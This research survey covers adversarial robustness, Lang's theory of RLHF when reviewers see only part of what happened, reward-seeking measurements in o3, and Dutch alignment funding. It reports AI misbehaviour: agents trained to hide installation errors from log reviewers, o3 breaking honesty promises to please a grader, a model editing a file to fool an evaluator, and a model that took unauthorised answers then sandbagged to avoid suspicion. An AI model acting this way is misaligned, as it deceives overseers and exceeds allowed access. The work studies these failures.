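Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a target feature's reading because they overlap with it. On ordinary inputs few other features are active, and the network can learn to ignore small readings. An attacker can change many features slightly at once. If 50 features each overlap the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the target's reading rises by 0.5, although no single change is noticeable.

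Gorton and Lewis (2025) developed this idea at Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. This would explain why attacks look like noise, since they combine many unrelated features, and why robust networks are usually less accurate, since they would have to give up some of the features that superposition lets them store. If they are right, making a network robust would also make it easier to interpret.

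Their toy models represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they made the features rarer, the models packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped where features settled into opposite pairs. They also tested whether making models more robust would reduce superposition. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. These models were more robust and held fewer features per dimension.

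To test real networks, they used versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy, assuming that more tightly packed features are harder to reconstruct. More robust networks had lower error. They could not change superposition in a real network to test whether its robustness would change too.

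### When adversarial training adds features

If adversarial training works by reducing superposition, the effective number of features should fall in every network. Bereska and colleagues tested this on networks of many sizes, using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). They also varied the difficulty of the task by using between two and ten classes.

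The feature count rose with two classes, at most doubling, but usually fell with ten, by up to 60%, and it fell further on images of clothes than on images of digits. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. Networks with one hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in late layers, but the late gains vanished when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

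They conclude that the effect of adversarial training on the number of features depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity. A network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without it drops some features. The overall trends are statistically clear, but not every result fits. Mild adversarial training sometimes added features where stronger training removed them, and some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three.

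Bereska and colleagues estimated each trend from pooled measurements on ordinary and attacked images, which may also exaggerate the growth. Gorton and Lewis found that strong attacks can activate many more features, 351 instead of 126 per image in ResNet-18's last stage. Some of the growth could therefore come from the attacks rather than from a change in the network. Bereska and colleagues also plotted the two kinds of image separately, and the gap between them was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.

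### Related experiments in 2026

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, changed the amount of superposition directly. They put a narrow layer just before a classifier's output, so that the directions for its classes had to overlap. In an artificial task, the best attack on class *j* in favour of class *k* changes the input in proportion to

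*W_e*ᵀ(*w_k* − *w_j*)

where *W_e* maps the input to the narrow layer and *w_j* and *w_k* are the directions for the two classes. The attacks that a standard search found were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image transformers. With two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, and some attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they do not claim it is necessary.

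Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, asked which features a toy model drops under adversarial training. The data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and the model dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels tested. But the design made this result likely, because strong features were 30 times larger than weak ones, and the attacker's budget, 10% of the average input, was several times the largest value a weak feature could have. Elimadi also left out very sparse data, where models keep all their features with or without adversarial training.

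A second study, Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), is more useful to people who inspect models. Bereska had proposed reverse-engineering robust models in 2024 but had not done it. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small with and without attacks on its word vectors, then searched for circuits with EAP-IG, the method Hanna and colleagues had developed. On a task that requires choosing the correct one of two names, the model trained with attacks (the robust model) had 26% fewer active features than the ordinary model. A circuit that recovered 95% of the robust model's performance needed 2,000 connections, compared with 16,000 for the ordinary model. At 85% the two needed the same number, and at 70% the ordinary model needed fewer. The result covers one task in one small model, but circuits have been least informative about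 safety in the last few per cent of performance.

### Where the results conflict

Different tasks may explain why the two ResNet-18 results seem to contradict each other. Gorton and Lewis's networks sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, while the Amsterdam group's networks had only ten classes. If the Amsterdam group's explanation is right, the same network should have less spare capacity with 1,000 classes and so should lose features. The toy models were also short of capacity, with five features for every dimension.

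The real conflict is over whether robustness requires less superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect a fundamental trade-off, whereas Bereska and colleagues found networks that became more robust as their effective features increased. That would refute the general claim if *F* measured interference, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
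| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | features per dimension, from the weights | lower |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet-18 | autoencoder's reconstruction error | lower |
| Bereska and colleagues | effective features, from activations | higher or lower |
| Stevinson and colleagues | overlap between class directions | not tested |
| Elimadi, GPT-2 small | reconstruction error and active features | lower |

The effective number of features can rise without any change in overlap. In the two-neuron example, going from the last row to the first raises the ratio from 0.59 to 2.00 while all four directions stay the same. Adversarial training may simply make a network use its features more evenly.

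Reconstruction error is no more reliable as a measure of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for a lower error besides superposition, but hidden states that vary mainly along a few directions are also easier to reconstruct. Elimadi found that adversarial training concentrated GPT-2's hidden states in this way. Stevinson and colleagues found that when stronger regularisation squeezed an image transformer's representations into fewer dimensions, attacks on the model followed the overlaps more closely. Reconstruction error could therefore fall even as interference increases.

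### An experiment that could decide

The first step would be to find out which measure follows overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known feature directions *d_i*, and measures superposition as the average, over all features, of

max |*d_i* · *d_j*|, taken over every other feature *j*

Researchers could vary this overlap while keeping the features equally active, then vary how evenly the features are active while keeping the overlap fixed. A good measure of superposition should change only in the first case.

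They could then train classifiers of several widths on data with known features, with and without adversarial training. In half of the adversarially trained networks, a penalty would hold the overlap between features at the level of the ordinary network. If these networks became as robust as the others, reducing superposition could not be the main way adversarial training works. If most of the gain in robustness disappeared, Gorton and Lewis would be right about such networks. The most informative cases would be wide networks on easy tasks, where the Amsterdam group saw the number of features increase.

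Bereska and colleagues propose related experiments, such as limiting superposition through a network's design and measuring how its robustness changes. They also suggest training a single autoencoder on both an ordinary and a robust network, which could show whether the robust network's extra features are new defences or replace vulnerable features.

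## Learning from human feedback when people see only part of what happened, 2024–2026

Leon Lang, who prepared the RLHF lecture for the master's course on foundation models, studied a weakness in human feedback, which is that people can only reward what they see. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer usually hasn't read the web pages behind it, and few people read everything a software agent prints while it works. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a system in such cases. Lang's co-authors, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons, were all at the University of California, Berkeley, where an AI safety centre hosted Lang for part of the project.

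### Choosing by believed return

The theory describes what a system does as a sequence of states *s*. Each state has a reward, and the return *G*(*s*) is the total reward of the sequence, possibly discounted. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest average return, *J*(*π*).

RLHF usually assumes that people choose between two sequences by the same formula as between two answers, with returns in place of scores. The larger the difference in return, the more likely they are to prefer the better sequence. If people see everything, each choice probability reveals the difference between two returns. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine *G* up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

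Now suppose the person sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. Several sequences could have produced that log, and the person gives each one a probability *B*(*s* | *o*). The believed return of the log is the average

Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) *G*(*s*), summed over all sequences *s*

Lang and colleagues assume that people choose between logs by the same formula, but using believed returns.

Ordinary RLHF treats those choices as judgements of what really happened. It infers differences in believed return from the choice probabilities but treats them as differences in actual return. It therefore learns *G*_obs(*s*), the believed return of whatever the person sees when *s* happens. Training then maximizes the policy's average *G*_obs, written *J*_obs(*π*), which measures how good the behaviour looks. More comparisons don't help, because the reward model only gets better at predicting the same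 mistaken judgements. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

The one exception is that *J*_obs would equal *J* if people knew the system's exact policy and how its environment responds, and updated their beliefs perfectly. They could then even give correct feedback without observing the system's behavior, by calculating the policy's average return, but nobody who rates a language model's answers meets these conditions.

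### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A person can misjudge a sequence in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

*E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G*_obs(*s*) − *G*(*s*))

*E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*_obs(*s*))

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives *E*⁺(*π*) and *E*⁻(*π*). The researchers compare the policy that RLHF selects with the truly best policy, *π**.

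A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than *π** and people overestimate it more than they overestimate *π**. It shows overjustification if it is truly worse than *π** but people underestimate it less. An overjustifying system gives up too much performance to show its work. The researchers compare it to a doctoral student with a one-hour weekly meeting who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the full hour on it, which leaves the supervisor better informed but leaves no time to plan the next steps.

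Their main theorem, which Foote proved, assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If RLHF then selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, so *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ is always equal to *G*_obs − *G*. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

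*E*⁺(*π*) − *E*⁻(*π*) = *J*_obs(*π*) − *J*(*π*)

The selected policy *π* looks better than *π** but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for *π* than for *π**. The left-hand side must be larger too, which means that

[*E*⁺(*π*) − *E*⁺(*π**)] + [*E*⁻(*π**) − *E*⁻(*π*)] > 0

At least one bracket has to be positive. A positive first bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive second one means overjustification.

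Much of this follows directly from the definitions, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often either failure happens or how bad it is. It does rule out a third kind of failure in this setting. "Deceptive" here means only that the system causes false beliefs because doing so raises its score. The system need not intend to mislead anyone, or even represent the fact that someone is reading the log.

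### An agent that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install Nvidia drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, and a reviewer later reads the log. Once the drivers are installed, the agent can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a command that discards error messages. With that command, a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one does not.

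Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + *r*, where *r* is how much the reviewer minds the hiding. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability *p*. If the log mentions only the drivers, the reviewer assigns probability *h* to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − *h* to it having simply stopped there.

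| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average return | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 11 − 15(1 − *p*) | 11 − 15(1 − *p*) |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 11 − (15 + *r*)(1 − *p*) | 11 − (10 + *h*(5 + *r*))(1 − *p*) |

When *p* = 0.5, *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, normal logging has the highest true return, 3.5, compared with 3 for hiding errors and 1 for stopping. But hiding errors looks best to the reviewer, at 4.5, so RLHF selects it. The reviewer overestimates its return by 1.5 on average, because a hidden failure happens half the time and looks like −2 when its true return is −5.

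Comparing the last two rows shows when the agent will hide its errors. Hiding looks better whenever

*h* < 5/(5 + *r*)

With *r* = 1, honest logging looks better only if the reviewer is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. With *r* = 5, the threshold drops to 50%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with different values of *h* and *r*, the agents switched to honest logging exactly where the formula predicts.

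Too much suspicion can also lead RLHF to select the wrong behavior. If *p* is only 0.1, installing CUDA isn't worth the risk, and the agent should stop. But if *h* is 0.9 and *r* is 1, the reviewer rates stopping at −4.4 because they suspect a hidden failure. They rate a logged attempt that will probably fail at −2.5, so RLHF selects that instead. This is overjustification, since the agent makes a bad attempt only to show that it isn't hiding one. Whenever *p* is above zero but below 1/3, RLHF never selects stopping, however suspicious the reviewer is. A hidden attempt always looks better to the reviewer than stopping, because it either produces the same log or visibly succeeds.

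In a second example, the agent is asked to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default settings report only errors, so a log with no mention of NumPy could mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. If the reviewer is 90% sure that it succeeded, the agent learns to skip NumPy and still get credit for installing it. If the reviewer is only 10% sure, the agent learns to print a long report that the reviewer would prefer not to see.

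### What feedback leaves open

These failures arise partly because ordinary RLHF assumes that people see everything. Lang and colleagues next asked how much a learning algorithm could recover if it were given an exact model of what the person believes after seeing each log.

The table of beliefs *B*(*s* | *o*), written **B**, turns a return function into a believed return for each log. If a return function *G*′ has a believed return of zero for every log, someone with the values *G* + *G*′ would make exactly the same choices as someone with the values *G*, so no algorithm could use their feedback to tell them apart. The researchers define the ambiguity as the set of all such *G*′ that are sums of rewards for individual states. Lang proved that the person's choices determine the true return up to this ambiguity and a constant.

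In the CUDA example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Both kinds of success have a reward of 10. If the reviewer thinks they are equally likely, rewards of 110 for success with hidden errors and −90 for success with normal logging would also average 10, so the reviewer would make the same choices. An algorithm that inferred those rewards would train the agent to hide its errors, even if it used an exact model of the reviewer's beliefs.

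The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Only one log has two explanations, which are that the agent stopped after installing Python or that it succeeded silently. The states in the first explanation also occur in logs that have only one explanation, so the value of stopping there can be worked out from those logs. The value of a silent success then follows from the average over the two explanations.

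The researchers tested this with a simulated reviewer. They trained one reward model in the ordinary way and another to account for the reviewer's beliefs, then computed the best policy under each. All ten training runs gave the same result in every case.

| Task | Chance of success | Reviewer's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors |
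| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | installs with normal logging | stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | stops | installs with default logging (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | installs with a long report | installs with default logging (best) |

Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, while RLHF that modelled the evaluators' beliefs found it in three. But both CUDA cases involve ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. The method therefore worked reliably only in cases where the theory guarantees success.

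In practice, an algorithm would have to estimate the person's beliefs. Lang also proved that small mistakes are tolerable when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed table differs from **B** by at most a small amount *ρ*, the error in the inferred return is at most

*ρ* · ‖*G*‖ · *Q*

where ‖*G*‖ measures the size of the true return and *Q* is a number that depends on **B**. If **B** comes close to leaving an ambiguity, *Q* can be very large and even a small mistake may matter. The researchers also give an example with ambiguity in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

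### Beliefs about features

The beliefs in the CUDA example fit in a table of five logs and eight sequences. But an agent with ten options at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible action sequences, and no reviewer has a probability for each. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a purely theoretical follow-up, Lang and Forré instead assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or has a security hole. Patrick Forré, also at the University of Amsterdam, was Lang's doctoral supervisor.

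They describe a person by three sets of numbers. The ontology *λ* gives the true strength of each feature *i* in everything the system could do. The feature belief *ε* gives the strength that the person believes each feature has, after seeing an observation. The weight *R_i* is how much the person values feature *i*. The true return of a behaviour *ξ* and the score that the person gives to an observation *o* are then

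*G*(*ξ*) = Σ *λ_i*(*ξ*) *R_i*

score(*o*) = Σ *ε_i*(*o*) *R_i*

A human belief model consists of the list of features, the ontology, the feature beliefs and anything known in advance about the weights. An algorithm that has this model can work out the weights from the person's scores and apply them to the true features.

For example, suppose that children care about four features of a story and that a child called Alice scores four stories.

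| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lesson | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Solving the two equations from stories 2 and 4 gives weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. The four stories' scores are enough to predict how much Alice would like any story with a known mix of these features.

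Suppose a reviewer scores samples of code, one of which has a security hole that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer doesn't notice a hole in any other sample either, the scores contain no information about how much the reviewer minds security holes. A return function that rewards holes would fit the scores as well as one that penalizes them. Adding one sample with a hole that the reviewer notices solves the problem, although the reviewer still misjudges the earlier sample.

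Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the scores determine the true return. This is guaranteed if the true features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the reviewer believes are present in the observations. Reviewers therefore have to notice each kind of harm at least some of the time, but they don't have to understand everything they see or give correct feedback on every example. The guarantee doesn't cover a kind of harm that no reviewer ever recognises.

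Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. If it were known that a child's weight for scariness is always the opposite of the weight for moral lessons, Alice would not need to score the third story.

### Building a belief model from a foundation model

Nobody has a full list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore looked for a substitute model that covers the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and scores that the true model allows. They proved that a complete substitute of this kind leads to the correct return, even if the true model is unknown. A substitute is guaranteed to cover the true model if a linear translation correctly converts its features to the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened.

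In one example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The reviewer looks from below and can't tell which row the hand is in. A model that allows a different reward for each position leaves some ambiguity, because mirror-image positions look the same to the reviewer. Assuming that rewards stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected removes the ambiguity, and the resulting model covers that of a reviewer who doesn't care about orientation.

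For real systems, they propose using a foundation model's hidden states as the features:

1. Give a capable model the full record of what the AI system did, and take its hidden state as the true features.
2. Make a second version of the model that represents only what the reviewer would understand from the observation.
3. Train a linear probe on the second version's hidden states to predict the reviewer's scores.
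4. Apply the same probe to the first version's hidden states, and use the result as the return when training the AI system.

Some evidence, partly from sparse autoencoders, suggests that language models represent many human concepts as directions in their hidden states, so a suitable linear translation may exist. Lang and Forré call the second step the most speculative. If the reviewer only lacks information, developers could run the same model on just what the reviewer saw. If the reviewer also lacks ability, developers could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use a copy from earlier in training. Lang and Forré acknowledge that the prompt might change what the model writes without changing its hidden states. The guarantee is also weaker if people compare observations instead of scoring them.

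The simplest version differs from ordinary RLHF only in that the reward model is trained on just what the reviewer saw. After training, it takes the full record as input. This should be fairly easy to test.

A more basic weakness of the proposal is that a capable model probably has a feature for what a reviewer would think of the work. A probe that read only this feature could predict the scores perfectly, but when applied to the full record, it would still reward whatever looks good. In the theory's terms, the substitute model would not be complete, because two different sets of weights would fit the same scores. The developers would need some other reason to prefer the right set.

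### Lang's thesis

Both studies are chapters of Lang's doctoral thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning* (2026), for which he received his doctorate on 2 February. According to the University of Amsterdam's notice of the defence, Forré supervised the thesis and Rick Quax co-supervised it. The first part generalises Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of measuring information. The second is about making AI systems safer by improving how reward models are learned and optimised.

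Another chapter proves that a reward model can have low error on its training data and still lead to significant regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the trained policy. This happens because training the policy changes how often each behaviour occurs.

For example, suppose a behaviour worth 0 makes up one in 10,000 training examples, and the reward model gives it a score of 100. The reward model scores all other behaviours correctly, and the best of them is worth 10. The model's average error is only 0.01, but a policy trained to maximise the score will choose the worthless behaviour every time and get 0 instead of 10.

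Fixing this problem would not fix deceptive inflation, which can arise even when the reward model has learned people's judgements perfectly. The reverse is also true, because this problem can arise even when people see everything.

### How far the theory reaches

Lang and colleagues accept that real people don't calculate the average return of every possible explanation for a log, but they expect real feedback to be at least as bad as feedback from their idealised reviewer. They also give an example where no set of choices by the reviewer would make an agent aim for the best outcome. The agent can aim for outcome *a*, *b* or *c*. Outcome *c* is the best, but it looks the same as *b* to the reviewer, and aiming for it occasionally leads to *a* instead. If the reviewer's choices favour the shared appearance of *b* and *c*, the agent aims for *b*, because that never risks ending in *a*, and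 if they favour *a*, it aims for *a*.

A more serious simplification is that the reviewer's beliefs never change. Suppose the reviewer of the CUDA installation learned that the agent always hides its errors. A log that mentions only the drivers would then certainly mean a hidden failure, so *h* would rise to 1 and honest logging would look better. But the reviewer would first have to discover the hiding. The suspicion might also last too long, because an agent that always logs its attempts never produces the silent log that could restore the reviewer's trust. The agent would then keep trying even if the chance of success later fell so low that it should stop.

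The experiments used tiny environments and simulated reviewers, so the best evidence that the problem is real comes from other studies. Lang and Forré cite a 2017 simulation in which people rewarded a robot hand for holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. In 2024, other researchers found that a language model edited a file to make a simulated evaluator believe it had completed a checklist. Another group found that models trained with RLHF could mislead people who had too little time or skill to check the models' answers or programs.

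In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Lang argues more generally that no feedback can be reliable against every possible AI, because any system that gives feedback relies on observations of the world, which a sufficiently capable AI could fake. The methods for collecting feedback may therefore have to improve as AI systems become more capable.

### Models that please their grader

In the theory, a system can learn to look good without representing the person who judges it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether OpenAI's o3 and other models do represent their judge and act on what they believe it rewards. The researchers are from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.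 The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

This is hard to measure directly, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. If the prompt states the grader's preferences, a capable model may suspect a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 suspected a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

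The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, as Slocum and colleagues had done with false facts. They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is the difference

(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

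A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The two had to conflict because models otherwise guessed one party's wishes from another's. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law requires a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

In tests on models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, the method correctly identified whom each model was pleasing. The researchers then applied it to copies of o3 saved during a training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend varied between tests. Its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

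One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest with its supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points. It was 86 points in a version of the model trained to cheat on tests for reward.

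These results support the concern behind Lang's theory but don't test it. The grader was a program rather than a person with a partial view, and the documents explicitly described what it rewarded. A grader that rewards finished tasks more than honesty has the wrong criteria, which is a different problem from missing part of what happened. The late copy of o3 was also an intermediate version, and safety training might have changed its behaviour.

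Højmark and colleagues describe an incident with Anthropic's Claude Mythos that most closely connects the two lines of research. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It took a reviewer's possible suspicion into account in its written reasoning, while the agent in the CUDA example learns to do something similar through training.

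Some evidence also suggests that models represent their graders without mentioning them. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes, a monitor of hidden states found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Changing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. These findings make it more likely that a reward probe of the kind Lang and Forré propose would detect what the reviewer will think instead of what the reviewer values.

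Even a correct return function might not ensure that a model shares its developers' aims. Lang's theory is about which behaviour training rewards, and a better model of people's beliefs could make those rewards more accurate. But a model that seeks reward would score as highly as one that shares the developers' aims if it correctly predicted the grader's judgements. Training would then favour neither, and the difference might appear only when the grader was absent or could no longer check the work.

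## How much alignment research there is by late 2026, and why

The second half of Lang's thesis, *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, is meant to "decrease the risks of future advanced AI". Few other researchers in Amsterdam have described their own work that way, though the number depends on what counts as alignment research. A strict count includes only work whose stated aim is alignment, so it leaves out fairness research and any interpretability research done for other reasons, even if safety researchers later use the results.

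### Theses and papers

The university's repository holds at least four theses on bias, human values or alignment, but only Lang's passes the strict test. Van der Wal's is about bias. *Towards language models that benefit us all* develops an alignment method, but its purpose is to make models represent various social groups and speakers of different languages.

*Aligning language models with human understanding and behavior* (2025) is harder to classify. Part of the thesis covers weak-to-strong alignment, in which a strong model has to learn from weaker human supervision, a standard way to frame the problem of overseeing very capable systems. It proposes repeated rounds of training on preferences, in which weak teachers and strong students learn from each other. But the reason it gives for this work is that misaligned models perform less well in practical applications. Amsterdam therefore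 has two alignment theses if this one is counted for its subject, but only one if a thesis must also be motivated by safety. Bereska, who describes his research as "dedicated to enhancing AI safety", is still a doctoral candidate and could add another.

At least five papers since 2023 meet the same standard, and all five have Lang or Bereska as an author. Four are on Lang's publication list: the two studies of human feedback, the proof that a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret, and a 2023 workshop paper with Teun van der Weij and Simon Lermen that tested whether language models try to avoid being shut down in written scenarios. The fifth is the review by Bereska and Gavves. A wider search would probably find more, and a looser standard would include some of Hanna's work.

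### Staff and teaching

None of the six faculty members on AMLab's staff list gives alignment or safety as a topic, though such lists miss relevant people, as Lang's own entry shows. The lab has also lost the two staff members who supervised the most relevant doctoral work. It now lists Patrick Forré, who supervised Lang, and Nalisnick, who supervised Verma, as alumni.

When AMLab had its own post to fill, it chose the field of AI for science, which the University of Amsterdam's *Assistant Professor in AI for Science (AI4Science)* describes as "maturing into a foundational discipline".

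The ILLC has moved somewhat closer to alignment research. Its 2021 vacancy, *Tenure track assistant professor in responsible artificial intelligence*, offered a permanent job to a candidate who did well over five years. Its October 2026 vacancy in language processing went further and named AI alignment as one of several areas. The ILLC may gain its first permanent alignment specialist if it appoints someone who works mainly on the subject, but it could just as well appoint someone who studies reasoning models.

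Alignment is taught in one section of the master's course on foundation models. Bereska lists the section's three topics but not its hours, so it can be compared only roughly with the compulsory fairness course, which lasts four weeks. Bereska also supervised student projects on reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Of the three doctoral students who prepared the section, Bakker has left and Lang has graduated, so the section will continue only if someone else takes it over.

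### Who pays

At the start of December 2026, ILLC listed 54 active grants with budgets totalling about €33 million. Only one, Hanna's fellowship from OpenAI, is for alignment in the strict sense, and it makes up 0.4% of the total. The institute also studies logic, philosophy and music, so a fairer comparison is with its other grants for work on AI and language.

| Grant | Funder | Budget |
|---|---|---|
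| Hanna, alignment fellowship | OpenAI | €138,000 |
| Hanna, interpretability fellowship | Google | €200,000 |
| Titov, modular neural networks | NWO | €1.5 million |
| Kamps, AI for open government | Dutch government | €1.5 million |
| Zuidema, InDeep | NWO | €1.9 million |
| Shutova, language technology and cultural contexts | European Research Council | €2.0 million |

Shutova's project uses "alignment" in its title to mean fitting language technology to different cultures. Both of Hanna's fellowships end on 31 December 2026. Unless a new grant arrives, the ILLC will begin 2027 with no money specifically for alignment in the strict sense.

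Lang's work at the Informatics Institute also depended on foreign support. From September 2023 to February 2025, Open Philanthropy gave Lang more than $76,000 to shift a doctorate from abstract information theory to AI safety and alignment. Lang had already spent most of November 2022 to June 2023 in Berkeley, first in a training programme for alignment researchers and then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. A visit to an AI safety lab in Cambridge followed later. Lang's interest in AI safety had begun in Amsterdam, with a monthly reading group that Lang ran for about ten students from 2018 to 2020, years before Bereska and others founded theirs.

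Lang's grant and Hanna's OpenAI fellowship together come to roughly €210,000. Three recent NWO grants on ILLC's list are worth between €336,000 and €360,000 each, enough to pay for one doctoral student for four years. Open Philanthropy also supported the EAP-IG project, so total alignment funding is higher, but it is still tiny compared with ROBUST's €87.3 million budget.

Sandro Pezzelle has tried to raise more money with a proposal to the Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government. Judging by its title, "Proactive Alignment through Mechanistic Alerts" would use a model's internal workings to warn of problems. In November 2026, ILLC still listed it under *Projects in preparation*, with a start date of January 2026 but no budget or result. The proposal may have failed, or ILLC may not have updated the entry.

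The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and supported 60 projects with a total of £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about €31 million for researchers worldwide, slightly less than NWO and the Ministry of Economic Affairs may contribute to ROBUST alone. The institute planned to open another round in the summer, but its *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, so researchers who depend on foreign funds can't count on them every year.

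### Other Dutch universities

Dutch public money funds some projects called "alignment", though not quite in the strict sense. In January 2026, NWO awarded a grant to Kim Baraka, an assistant professor of computer science at the Vrije Universiteit, to study how people and robot assistants misunderstand each other. According to VU Amsterdam's *Again research projects Open Competition ENW-M launched* (2026), agents fail to suit their users, and users misjudge what the agents can do. Inferring what a user wants is part of alignment, but the project leaves out systems too capable for people to check, since a person can usually see when a robot has fetched the wrong thing.

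NWO also gave €2.3 million to the Value Alignment in Medical AI Lab, according to Utrecht University's *Leendert van Maanen and Baptist Liefooghe join grant-awarded ELSA Lab*. The lab studies whose values medical AI should follow and how patients can help decide. EWUU (2026), an alliance of institutions in Eindhoven, Wageningen and Utrecht that provided the seed money, wants medical AI to be "valuable, trustworthy, and human-centered". Despite its name, the lab works on trustworthy AI, and its grant is about 11 times the size of Lang's and Hanna's combined.

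The clearest example of a post for AI safety is at the University of Groningen, which in 2025 advertised an 18-month postdoc on ways to combine different people's safety requirements for AI systems. According to the advertisement, *Postdoc in Computational social choice for AI Safety*, the money came from ARIA, a British government research agency that wants safety standards for "transformational AI".

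The rule for combining people's requirements matters. Suppose, for example, that five people say they would accept a yearly chance of a serious accident of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 in a million. The average is 20, far more than four of them would accept, and the fifth person could raise it further by saying 900. The median is 3, and the fifth person cannot raise it by exaggerating. The Groningen project seeks rules with provable properties of this kind. Ghebreab had argued in Amsterdam that conflicts between people's values come before the technical problem of alignment, and a safety programme is funding this project to study such conflicts.

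Yftah Ziser, an assistant professor in Groningen, was also looking for a postdoc in March 2026. *Postdoc in LLM Alignment* (Ziser, 2026) lists safety steering and robust refusals alongside factual errors and unequal treatment of different groups and languages. Groningen has therefore recently recruited for alignment at least as much as Amsterdam, although Amsterdam has a much larger role in national AI programmes.

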